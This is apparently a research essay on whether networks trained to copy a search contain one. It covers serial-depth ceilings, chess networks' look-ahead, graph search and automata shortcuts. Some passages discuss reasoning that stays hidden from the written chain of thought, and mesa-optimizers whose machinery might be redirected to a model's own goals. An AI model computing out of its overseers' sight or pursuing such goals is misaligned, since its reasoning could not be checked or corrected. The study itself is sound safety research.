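For the shuffled greedy search on the five-vertex row, the model could write one chain, consisting of a random vertex order followed by the greedy pass, and return the set it reaches. Each of the four possible sets would then be as likely as in the original search.

Calculating the loss is harder. If the recorded answer is {B, D}, one order in five leads to it. A single chain follows only one order, so it gives that answer a probability of 1 or 0, and a loss of zero or infinity. Averaging the probability over the possible orders gives 1/5, so the correct loss is −ln(1/5), or 1.61. Averaging the losses of separate chains gives a different number. A model trained on that average does best when every chain works out all four probabilities, which is more work than running the search once.

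Another option is to reward the model whenever its answer matches the recorded one. This would train away the search's mistakes. A model that always returns {A, C, E} matches 47% of the time, but a perfect emulator matches only 31% of the time because its random choices often differ from the recorded ones. (If the search always returns the same answer to a given problem, rewarding matches causes no such distortion.)

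Developers can avoid this by sampling chains until one reaches the recorded answer, then training on that chain as if it had been in the text. Once the model's chains follow the search's probabilities, this takes an average of five attempts for {B, D} and a million for an answer that the search gives once in a million runs. The chains kept for training may not resemble the steps of the original search.

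Finding any useful chain of steps can be hard at first. Suppose the answer is the parity of a secret selection from 30 bits. There are about a billion possible selections, and a nearly correct guess usually predicts the answer no better than chance. A trace of running parities reveals the selection one bit at a time, because the running parity changes only at selected bits. Amiri and colleagues cite several proofs that intermediate steps in the training data make such problems easier to learn.

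### Ceilings on unwritten computation

The formal definition of opaque serial depth has two parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first define the depth of a function *f* as

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*,

where *C* may have at most polynomially many gates in the number of the network's weights. They then mark some points in the model's computation as readable, including its inputs, its outputs and usually the tokens of its chain of thought. Each readable point *u* is some function *f*ᵤ of the readable points that feed into it. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of depth(*f*ᵤ).

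Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. A layer of four units that each read four numbers has a depth of at most four, for example: one for the multiplications, two for adding the products in pairs, and one for the function that each unit applies to its sum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with *T* as the length of the text in tokens:

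| Model | Upper bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

They also wrote a program that finds such bounds in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and only a few process any given token. The model had 91 billion weights and used about 11 billion per token. The program gave it a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

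Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but they calculated the mixture-of-experts figure for a text of 512 tokens and the Gemma figure for Gemma's maximum length. This difference explains little of the gap. In the Gemma formulas, each layer that attends to the whole text adds 2 log₂ *T*, so lengthening the text from 512 to 131,072 tokens would add about 450 to the mixture-of-experts figure. The number of layers may matter more, since the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 and an ordinary model with so few would also be shallow.

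Other designs have much higher bounds. In a recurrent network, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model can store internal states in a permanent memory and read them back later, its size and the length of one text do not set a bound.

In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a more specific rule for which points count as readable. The model must have learned to produce material that people can understand there during initial training, later training must not add new kinds of output there, and developers must not modify the model to treat the output as another type of data. Developers can apply this rule before training begins. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

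Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier one, mainly because each of their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Bounds are therefore comparable only when they use the same gates. A high bound can also be misleading. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 units of depth from a repeated normalisation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

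Among open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard transformers to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A model that reasons for a thousand steps in internal states instead of words would multiply its depth by a thousand at once.

### What models solve without writing anything

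Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so at eight layers per round it has room for only three rounds of the greedy pass. A ceiling in the thousands doesn't mean that a model can take thousands of search steps in one forward pass, because most of the depth in each of Gemma's layers comes from adding up long lists of numbers.

Tests of models that must answer immediately give a more direct measure. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models easy competition problems and estimated each model's time horizon, the time people need to solve problems that the model solves half of the time. The human times are rough because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 estimated them for a typical entrant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

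Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Across 907 problems, it solved 45% when it answered at once and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The problems came mostly from less familiar competitions. The model could answer 80% to 90% of problems from better-known competitions at once, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised many answers.

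Meaningless text before the answer also helped. Counting from 1 to 300 raised the score from 45% to 51%, and rows of dots or placeholder Latin did about as well. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, dots did not improve on answering directly. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in without letting it do more steps in sequence, so the newer models may be using the extra positions for parallel calculations. The gain may be limited to arithmetic.

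The time a person needs to solve a problem doesn't measure the serial depth it requires. A problem that takes a person three minutes may consist mostly of calculations that a network can do in parallel, or of recalling facts that it has stored. A model that can follow only a short serial search could therefore solve half of the three-minute problems.

*Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, June 2026) estimates frontier models' time horizons without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues warn that such tests can underestimate a model, because it is unclear how far models fail to use their full ability when they have to answer at once. Extensive fine-tuning on similar problems might overcome this, but it could also teach the model new abilities.

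## What happens when networks are trained to copy a search?

Researchers can't see how human players search, so they can compare a model of human play only with the moves people made. When the search is a program, they can run it on any position and see what it returns, including its mistakes. But most experiments with known searches report how often the network succeeds, not whether it fails where the search does.

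### Learning Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The networks learned to predict each estimate from the position and the move. To play, a network scores every legal move in a separate forward pass and chooses the highest-scoring one.

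The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. In a tournament between programs, it earned a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish that produced its training data earned 2711. A gap of that size implies that the network would score about 9% of the points against Stockfish. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorisation can't explain the network's puzzle score, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

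Ruoss and colleagues also found that a smaller network, with eight layers and 9 million parameters, chose Stockfish's move in 63% of test positions. This measure is closer to a test of emulation than a puzzle score is, because repeating Stockfish's mistakes counts as a match. But it combines all the test positions, so it doesn't show how often the network errs when Stockfish errs. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because the choice of Stockfish's "best" move was arbitrary when several moves had the same value, and Stockfish's estimates were less accurate for whichever moves it evaluated first.

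The network's agreement with Stockfish was 62.2% when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and 63.0% when it had 500. This is only weak evidence that longer searches are no harder to copy, since the extra time may have changed few of Stockfish's choices and probably made its evaluations less noisy.

With the number of parameters held fixed, agreement rose from 60.7% with 8 layers to 61.6% with 16, then fell to 61.2% with 32. The deeper networks were also narrower, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The choice of training data had a much larger effect. Agreement was 48.2% when positions appeared in training as often as they do in real games, with common openings repeated many times, and 63.0% when each position had the same weight.

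Some of the network's failures came from missing information. The training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, so the network couldn't learn to choose a mate in three over a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans until its position was no longer winning. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were clearly winning, so some of the network's games included a little search. The network's input also left out almost all of the game's history, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

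Other failures look more like a lack of search. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder that the opponent refuted. The 9-million-parameter network's rating also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. The rating of a program that works out the consequences of moves from the rules would probably fall much less.

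### The same network with and without search

Some programs train a network on the results of their own search and then use the network to guide further searches. DeepMind reported in 2017 that its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which works this way, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played alone. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament included two chess programs of the same kind, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero:

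| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores each legal move | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds more than 400 points in every case. But Leela's network without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so a better forward pass can make up for most of what search adds to a weaker network.

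Monroe and colleagues trained a newer network, with 191 million parameters, on games in which an earlier network had examined 600 positions per move. In a tournament that used Ruoss and colleagues' largest network as the reference, its rating was 2374 when it picked moves directly and 2466 when it scored each legal move. Picking a move directly took 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 427 billion for the reference network. A better way to represent the geometry of the board accounted for part of the improvement, adding 83 rating points in a test on smaller networks.

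A better network also improves the search, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily close as networks improve. The new network added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine. Monroe and colleagues report ratings, puzzle scores and accuracy in predicting the search's moves, but they don't compare the network's mistakes with the search's. They note that accuracy can't reach 100%, partly because the search that produced the training games makes random choices.

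### Looking ahead within a forward pass

A network that plays well without an external search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on a 15-layer Leela network. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, ply 1 is the move to be chosen, ply 2 is the opponent's reply and ply 3 is the player's next move.

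The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of the position, such as where one pawn stood, so that the best move was no longer good. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. If the output changed a lot, that square held information the network was using.

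Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the piece lands at ply 3 typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. The network had therefore stored information about a later move and used it to choose the current one.

Two further experiments support this. One attention head often carries information from the landing square of ply 3 to the landing square of ply 1. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that link, one of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the probability of the right move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the landing square of ply 3 from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it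 on a network with random weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to plies 5 and 7. The landing square at ply 5 had a clear effect in many types of puzzle and almost none in others, depending on which moves landed on the same square. At ply 7, the classifier did only somewhat better than on a random network, so ply 7 seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the information about ply 3 of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives.

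It is less clear that this amounts to a search. A program that searches a game tree has to consider the opponent's replies. Changing the activations on the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect, although classifiers could read some information about the replies. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Researchers have found planning in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and interventions show that the plans affect the agents' moves. But these agents learned through reinforcement learning, not by copying a search, and at least one is a recurrent network that can carry a plan from step to step. They are therefore weaker evidence about what a fixed-depth network learns from a search's outputs.

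### Mistakes that the search does not make

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that the network failed to solve. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such failures in the same network, then gave the same positions to the search that the network was trained to copy. This is the most direct comparison of a network's errors with those of its search.

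Researchers first read out the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. For example, the classifier for ply 3 was up to 79% accurate on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones.

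The last layers seem to favour safe moves too strongly. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers to the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Since the change added no layers, the network's depth can't have been the obstacle for most of these puzzles.

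The search almost never makes these mistakes. The network is trained to match the share of visits that the search gives each move in a position. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move got the most visits in 99.4% of them, and its average share of visits was 93.1%. The network gave the right move an average probability of 16.9%. The average total variation distance between the network's move probabilities and the search's visit shares on these puzzles is therefore at least 0.76.

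These positions were selected because the network fails on them, so the distance is much smaller on typical ones. The comparison shows that the search doesn't share the network's mistakes, but it gives little evidence about whether the network shares the search's, because the search missed the solution in only 49 of the forgotten puzzles and in practically none of the 23,601 solved ones. The network also failed on those 49, but the published results don't show whether it chose the same wrong move.

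Training minimizes average loss, which helps explain why it didn't fix the problem. Compared with the layer before it, the final layer raises log loss by about 0.51 on forgotten puzzles but lowers it by about 0.50 on solved ones. Solved puzzles are nearly three times as common in this sample, so the final layer improves the average even though it spoils thousands of right answers. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions probably never occurred in training.

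A little search corrects many of the mistakes. Leela solved 54% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions, 92% with 128, and 99% with 2,048.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where a newer Leela network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another check 35.8%. They replaced the network's layers with approximations made of simpler, more interpretable parts and traced which parts affected each candidate move. The network processed the candidates largely in parallel and seemed to give too much weight to the defence of one pawn. Finding a mate in one requires no look-ahead beyond the move itself, so the error wasn't caused by a search too long for the network.

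### Longer mates

Mates of different lengths give a rough measure of how performance changes as the required search gets deeper. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested Monroe and colleagues' network on 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and on 4,465 mates in five. The network has to find a winning move at every turn, and it runs a new forward pass each time.

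Part of the decline with length comes simply from having to find more moves. If the position after the right first move is about as hard as a typical mate that is one move shorter, dividing each score by the one before it gives an estimate for the first move alone:

| Length of mate | Whole solution found | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
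| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

A mate in five takes nine plies, yet the network still seems to find the first move about three times in four. There is no number of plies beyond which it suddenly fails. Some long mates have familiar patterns or consist mostly of forced replies, so a network could find the first move without following the whole line.

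Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by letting it play against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. On a broader set of 100,000 puzzles, it rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move had been its second choice, and the training helped mostly with these near misses. The network still missed every solution to which it had originally given a probability below about 5%.

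Training only on puzzles had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 96.8% and removing almost half of the errors without adding a layer. The network was therefore already deep enough to solve many puzzles that it had missed when trained to copy the search. But this training also lowered its rating by about 258 points, so the experiment doesn't show that one network of this size could solve the additional puzzles and still play well in ordinary positions.

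Neither kind of training was meant to make the network copy the search more closely, and outside puzzles the training may have made the network's choices less like the search's.

### Searching graphs

It is hard to say how many layers a chess position requires, but graph problems make this easier to control. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without loops. Each problem gave a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network must follow before it can tell the right next vertex from the wrong ones.

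Researchers trained a six-layer network on 883 million graphs of up to 41 vertices. When they generated the graphs with a simple random method, most had a lookahead of only one or two, and the network did badly on larger lookaheads. When they generated all lookaheads equally often and removed helpful shortcuts, the same kind of network was almost perfect at every lookahead up to 20. When they left lookaheads above 12 out of the training data, the network still handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

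Saparov and colleagues then examined how the network found its answers. For each vertex, the network stored a set of vertices reachable from that vertex, and each layer joined these sets to extend their reach. If the reach doubles with each layer, five layers are enough for 32 steps. Unlike depth-first search, the network works on all the vertices at once, much like Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method.

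Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Training probably failed to find a solution that the network could have represented. Lack of depth is an unlikely explanation, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the path length.

This experiment measured only whether the network succeeded. When a graph had several paths to the goal, the training data used one at random, and the test counted a step along any of them as correct. The experiment therefore didn't show whether a network can emulate one particular search.

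In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found one reason why training can miss a solution. They studied how a simplified transformer determines whether two vertices in a graph are connected. With *L* layers, it can solve this problem exactly on graphs with a diameter (the largest number of steps separating two connected vertices) of up to 3^*L*. Three layers are therefore enough for a diameter of 27.

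Whether a network learns this method depends on its training data. Ye and colleagues proved that graphs within the limit push the network towards the exact method, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours each vertex has. When they trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified transformer and standard ones learned the exact method. A network that fails on small graphs may therefore be deep enough for them but have been trained on too many large ones. If the same is true of other searches, adding the results of very long searches to the training data could make a network worse at copying short ones.

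The shape of the graph can matter too. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but struggled on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests this is because a few coordinates can describe a vertex's place in a grid and make it easy to tell which other vertices it connects to, while separate chains have no such simple description.

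### Learning from written searches

A network can also learn from a record of the search's steps. In 2024, a transformer called Searchformer learned to solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles by writing out the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest solutions, before giving its answer. It did better than models trained on solutions alone, even when those models were five to ten times larger and had ten times as much training data.

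Searchformer's developers then trained it to use shorter traces. It found an optimal solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer steps than the original A\* search. A\* as they used it always returns an optimal solution, so the remaining errors came from the network. Because its traces were shorter, the final model also no longer followed the search it had first been trained to copy.

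Stream of Search trained a model on a number game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training records came from several simple search methods and included wrong turns and failed searches. This model solved about half of the new problems, compared with about a quarter for one trained only on correct solution paths. Saparov and colleagues note that such models still fall short of the searches they simulate, and that earlier work hadn't tested whether larger models would close the gap.

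Both projects mainly report success rates, although written searches make errors much easier to compare. When the model's answer is wrong, researchers can check each written step against the algorithm. If every step follows the algorithm, the model has reproduced a failure of the search, whereas a step that breaks the algorithm's rules is the model's own mistake.

Saparov and colleagues also trained models to write out a depth-first search on their graphs. This was easier to learn than giving the answer at once, and a constant number of layers was enough for graphs of any size. The models still had trouble learning the search as the graphs grew, even though depth was no longer the limit.

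## Must an accurate imitator contain a searcher?

Networks trained on a search's outputs don't always search. The graph networks of Saparov and colleagues joined sets of reachable vertices, and the chess network Leela looks a few plies ahead, but it isn't clear that it compares lines of play. The limits on serial depth could lead to two opposite conclusions about whether an accurate imitator has to search.

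The searcher argument concludes that the imitator must search:

1. An agent finds its answers by a long search.
2. Any procedure that gives the same answers needs about as much serial work as the search.
3. A procedure that does this much serial work to get these answers is running the search.
4. A model predicts the agent's answers accurately.
5. Therefore, the model runs the search.

The shortcut argument concludes that it cannot be searching, at least not silently:

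1. An agent finds its answers by a long search.
2. One forward pass has too little serial depth for a search of that length.
3. A model that predicts the answers in one pass must therefore use shortcuts instead of a search.
4. A model can exceed the depth of one pass only by writing text and reading it back.
5. Therefore, any deep search happens in the model's written reasoning.

### Does the same answer take the same serial work?

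The second premise of the searcher argument is false for many searches. For example, when the vertices form a row and the greedy pass visits them from one end to the other, it takes a thousand steps to reach a result that depends only on whether the vertex's position is odd.

The premise is doubtful even for P-complete searches. If NC is smaller than P, no method with a reasonable number of processors finishes in polylogarithmic time, but one could still finish in the square root of the search's running time, reducing a million steps to a thousand. The premise is most plausible for repeated squaring modulo a number whose factorisation is unknown, where cryptographers assume that almost no serial work can be saved.

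### Running four steps without replaying them

The third premise fails for a different reason. A lower bound on depth sets a minimum length for the longest chain of dependent steps, but it doesn't determine what those steps are.

Suppose that a greedy pass goes along a row of vertices in order, and that some neighbouring pairs have no edge. The pass only has to remember whether it accepted the previous vertex, so it has two states. A small transition table gives the verdict on the next vertex:

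| | Previous vertex accepted | Previous vertex rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Edge to previous vertex | Reject | Accept |
| No edge | Accept | Accept |

In an example with five vertices, the pass accepts the first. The next four steps are edge, edge, no edge, edge, so it rejects the second vertex, accepts the third and fourth, and rejects the fifth.

A parallel method can instead combine the tables in pairs:

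1. It combines the first two steps. Two edges in a row turn "accepted" into "rejected" and back, and "rejected" into "accepted" and back, so the combined table leaves the state unchanged.
2. At the same time, it combines the last two steps. After a missing edge the state is always "accepted", and the following edge turns this into "rejected", so the combined table always gives "rejected".
3. It combines these two tables. The result always gives "rejected", so the pass rejects the fifth vertex.

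This takes two rounds instead of four steps. A thousand steps would take ten rounds, and a million would take twenty.

The method is behaviourally equivalent to the greedy pass, because it always gives the same output, but it lacks algorithmic fidelity, because it goes through different steps to get there. It processes the last two steps of the pass before it has computed the state they start from. It computes what would happen if the pass had rejected the first vertex, which never occurs. And it never determines whether the pass accepted the second, third or fourth vertex.

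*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can simulate any process with a finite number of states. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the width grows with at most the square of the number of states. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Many processes have even shallower shortcuts. Liu, Ash and colleagues showed that constant depth is enough for a large class called solvable processes, which break down into counters and resettable memories. The row of vertices belongs to this class, because an edge flips the state and a missing edge resets it to "accepted". A network can find the last missing edge and count the edges after it. Here only one edge follows the last missing edge, and one is odd, so the pass rejects the fifth vertex.

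A process that can shuffle five cards in every possible way is not solvable in the group-theory sense. Under the standard conjecture that TC0 does not equal NC1, it has no constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width, so the depth of any polynomial-width shortcut must grow with the number of shuffles. An imitator can still combine tables in pairs instead of replaying the shuffles in order. This is a counterexample to the third premise, because the computation has to be deep but the imitator doesn't have to follow the original steps.

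The method works only with a small number of states, however. If each vertex can have edges to any of the previous ten, the pass has to track ten decisions, which gives 1,024 states and a width of up to about a million. With twenty decisions, the width can reach about a trillion. On an arbitrary graph of a thousand vertices, the pass may have to track hundreds of decisions, which would make the tables too large to store.

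Training can find such shortcuts. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned to simulate a wide variety of these processes, but the solutions were brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Networks trained to write out intermediate states, with a bias towards reading recent ones, learned step-by-step solutions instead. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes it as still an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over working through the sequence in order or combining its elements in pairs.

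### A shallow search is still a search

A procedure can be both a shortcut and a search, although the shortcut argument's third premise treats them as alternatives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. It defines a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer produced by training.

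A system can meet this definition without examining candidates one at a time. The full-width chess search to four plies meets it and has constant depth, so one forward pass could contain a search of this kind if the network were wide enough.

The definition also counts against the searcher argument, because it concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for ways to do so. So accurate imitation alone can't show that a system is an optimizer in this sense.

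The shortcut argument has another gap, because a model that lacks the depth for a search may also lack a shortcut and have to guess. Such a model can still predict well overall if search results are rare in the data.

### Why training might favour a search

Even if accuracy doesn't require a search, a search may be the easiest way for training to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and the environment has *N* kinds of problem that each need a different policy. If the trained system does *x* bits of searching on each problem, and it takes *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce a system that can do so, the total optimization applied to each problem is

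(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 20*x*. With ten kinds of problem, a system that never searches gets 100 bits per problem from training, while a system that spends all its training on learning to search gets 50. With a hundred kinds, the system that never searches gets 10 bits and the searching system still gets 50. Search is therefore more useful in varied environments.

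Hubinger and colleagues note that the computation available to the system limits *x*. If a fixed-depth network can manage at most 5 bits of search, then with a hundred kinds of problem it can reach at most 14 bits, 9 from training and 5 from search. Under their model, the network would rely mostly on stored heuristics and do a little search. The look-ahead found in chess networks may fit this description.

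The 2019 paper makes a stronger prediction about chess, suggesting that a network that learned to play well without a built-in search would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. Networks have since played at a high level using one pass per move or per legal move, and experiments have not found a clear tree search inside them. Strong play alone is therefore weaker evidence of a tree search than it may have seemed in 2019, though these results don't refute the prediction.

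Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure towards fast computation to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training can then prepare heuristics in advance. They conjecture that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. The four-ply search makes this doubtful, because it is already very shallow, and for some scoring formulas there may be no shallower way to find the best move than to compare the candidates.

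### Searching for what?

An imitator could also contain a search different from the agent's. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a competent predictor probably has to manage its own computation. To predict tomorrow's posts on an internet forum, for example, it can't model the whole world in equal detail and has to select what is relevant. They conclude that the predictor will be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". They also reject the idea that a very capable language model is only a loose collection of heuristics, because they think predicting agents like humans should require some optimization.

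The first of these arguments doesn't imply that the predictor repeats the human's search. The predictor would search over things to compute, while the person might be searching over chess moves or career plans. The predictor may not even need to search for what to compute, since a transformer's attention steps already use learned weights to select relevant text, without comparing alternative plans. The second argument is close to the searcher argument and has the same weakness, because a simpler rule can sometimes predict the results of someone's optimization.

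Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because people pursue long-term goals, a model that predicts them well should have the machinery for long-term optimization, even if it uses it only for prediction. They worry that later training could redirect that machinery toward the model's own goals, and that a predictor might search over programs to solve a problem and run a misaligned one. Both concerns depend on what the model contains, and predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

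The pseudonymous writer janus suggested in 2022 thinking of a language model as a simulator. On this view, the network works like a law of physics, and the agents are characters that appear in the text. The network can continue the story of a character with almost any goal, but does not share that goal. The question of whether the model searches is then ambiguous, because a character can carry out a search over many lines of text even if no single forward pass does.

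In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea for AI assistants. They argue that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model continues the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. They say this requires modelling the characters' beliefs and desires.

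Modelling a goal can take much less computation than searching for ways to achieve it. A reader can guess what a character will do from familiarity with similar stories, without considering the character's options one by one. A chess player in a story is harder to predict, because knowing that she wants to win isn't enough to work out which move she will find.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether an AI assistant has any agency beyond the character it simulates. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and plays the assistant to further them, to one that runs the character as an operating system would, with no goals of its own. The network could contain a search in either case.

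Hubinger also separates search from agency in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he writes that purely predictive training should give "a predictor, not an agent", even in the limit, and that this has held so far as models have grown. This view is compatible with the 2023 paper, since a model could contain optimization machinery and use it only to predict. He puts the chance that such training alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that require influencing the world over a long time.

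In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

### Imitating someone who keeps learning

A long search often changes the person doing it. A mathematician who works on a problem for a month may finish with concepts she didn't have at the start. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a transformer trained by imitation can't reproduce this process.

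Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q network, which learns to play Atari games by trial and error and repeatedly updates its weights. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of such a network as the network progresses from random to skilled play over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue in the learner's place. Byrnes expects the real learner to keep improving over the next ten million moves and the imitator not to. He thinks the only practical way to know the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out. Similarly, he says a model can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would extend to years of work in a new field.

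Byrnes thus accepts something like the searcher argument's second premise, applied to learning, but he concludes that the imitator fails, not that it contains a learner.

Several readers disagreed with parts of this. One pointed out that the limit comes from the transformer, not from imitation. A forward pass can carry out only about as many steps of gradient descent as the network has layers, however it was trained. A network with a large recurrent state could in principle store and update another learner's weights. Byrnes agreed that this was possible but doubted that training would ever find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

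Another reader argued that written notes remove the limit on serial depth. Byrnes replied that more text doesn't help if the model can't understand it. He proposed training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. Each forward pass would have to make sense of unfamiliar, interdependent concepts with the same fixed weights. Nobody had done this experiment when Byrnes described it, but he predicted that the model couldn't build on those concepts. The reader answered that a model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers could use quickly.

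Li and colleagues proved that a model that writes enough text can simulate any polynomial-time computation, including updates to another network's weights. The main obstacle for such a model is therefore the amount of text required, rather than its depth. If the learner updates each of its million weights a million times, and the model writes one token for each changed weight, it must write a trillion tokens. Byrnes acknowledges that a model can emulate any computer this way but considers it unrealistic. It is an open question whether a much shorter text could have nearly the same effect.

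A learner is much easier to imitate when it has little to remember, as with the transition tables. One reader trained a small recurrent network to copy a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The rule only has to keep a count and an average payout for each machine. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100.

Larger demonstrations are harder to interpret, because an imitator may copy a good strategy it saw late in training rather than the process that discovered it. One reader cited an experiment in which the imitator seemed to outperform its teacher, but withdrew that interpretation after Byrnes pointed out that the training data probably included later and better play. As a cleaner test, Byrnes suggested ending the recordings before the teacher has finished improving and checking whether the imitator does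 better than anything it saw.

### What holds for a single forward pass

The shortcut argument's second premise holds for one forward pass if the search has no shallow equivalent. A network with a hundred layers can't work through a million dependent steps. If it gives the right answers, it must be using a shallower method or results stored in its weights. So it can't be replaying the long search, but it could still be running a short or wide search of its own.

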